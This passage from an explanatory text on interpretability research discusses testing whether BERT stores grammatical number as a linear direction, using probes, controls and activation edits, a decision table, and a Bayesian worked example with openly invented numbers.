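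Their other results show that editing the wrong location could easily have made a true claim of linearity appear false. Editing only the subject's activation at layer 8 left 57.5% of verbs correct, partly because other words can carry the same information. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, "admires" also shows that the subject is singular. Edits based on the subject's activations had no effect in layers 10 to 12. By then the information had moved to the position of the missing verb, and editing it there at layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%.

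The table gives one way to decide in advance what each outcome would mean.

| Outcome | Decision |
|---|---|
| Linear probe meets the tolerance and beats the controls, and the edit reverses the verb | Keep assuming linearity for this feature here |
| Linear probe succeeds equally well on a random network | Treat the probe result as uninformative |
| Linear probe succeeds, but only a copy of the whole activation changes the verb | Give up the claim that BERT uses this direction |
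| Linear probe fails, the small nonlinear probe succeeds without memorising, and a nonlinear edit reverses the verb | Stop assuming linearity for this feature here |
| Both probes fail | Look at other locations before drawing any conclusion about linearity |

Hao and Linzen warn that their method can never prove that BERT doesn't use a linear encoding, since the search for directions may have missed it. Even without proof, the fourth outcome is a reason to drop the assumption of linearity and study the nonlinear alternative.

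### How much a result should change belief

Invented numbers can show how much one test is worth. Suppose a researcher starts out 80% confident that BERT stores the subject's number as a direction at the chosen location. If it does, a linear probe has a 90% chance of passing the test. If it doesn't, the probe still has a 30% chance of passing, perhaps because the layer is wide or the examples are easy. By Bayes' rule, the probability of linearity after a success is

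(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

After a failure, it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.36

A failure changes the researcher's belief much more than a success would, because the researcher expected the probe to succeed. After one failure, linearity is less likely than not, so it makes sense to put more work into nonlinear alternatives. A second failure, on an independent test with the same chances, would reduce the probability of linearity to about 0.08.

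The 30% chance of passing without linear storage matters as much as the prior. Kutluozen and colleagues give a reason to think 30% is often too low for wide networks. If a probe would pass 80% of the time without linear storage, a success raises belief only from 0.80 to 0.82. Controls make such false successes rarer. If the test also requires the probe to work on new nouns and beat a random network, the chance of passing might be 80% with linear storage and 10% without it. A success would then raise belief from 0.80 to 0.97.

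A reported success is weaker evidence when the researcher was free to redefine the feature. Suppose the researcher may try five definitions and report the first that a linear probe can read. For simplicity, suppose also that the attempts are independent and each keeps the original chance of success, 90% with linear storage and 30% without it. Without linear storage, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. With it, success is almost certain. A reported success therefore raises belief in linear storage only from 0.80 to 0.83. With unlimited attempts, success would be certain either way and belief would stay at 0.80. Real definitions overlap, so their results tend to agree and the evidence would weaken less, but readers can't adjust for this unless the researcher reports the failed attempts.

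The researcher can still change the definition if they then test the new one separately, as researchers did when they changed from colour to ownership in the Othello network. If the fifth definition passes one more test on fresh data, with the original chances of 90% and 30%, belief rises from 0.83 to 0.94.
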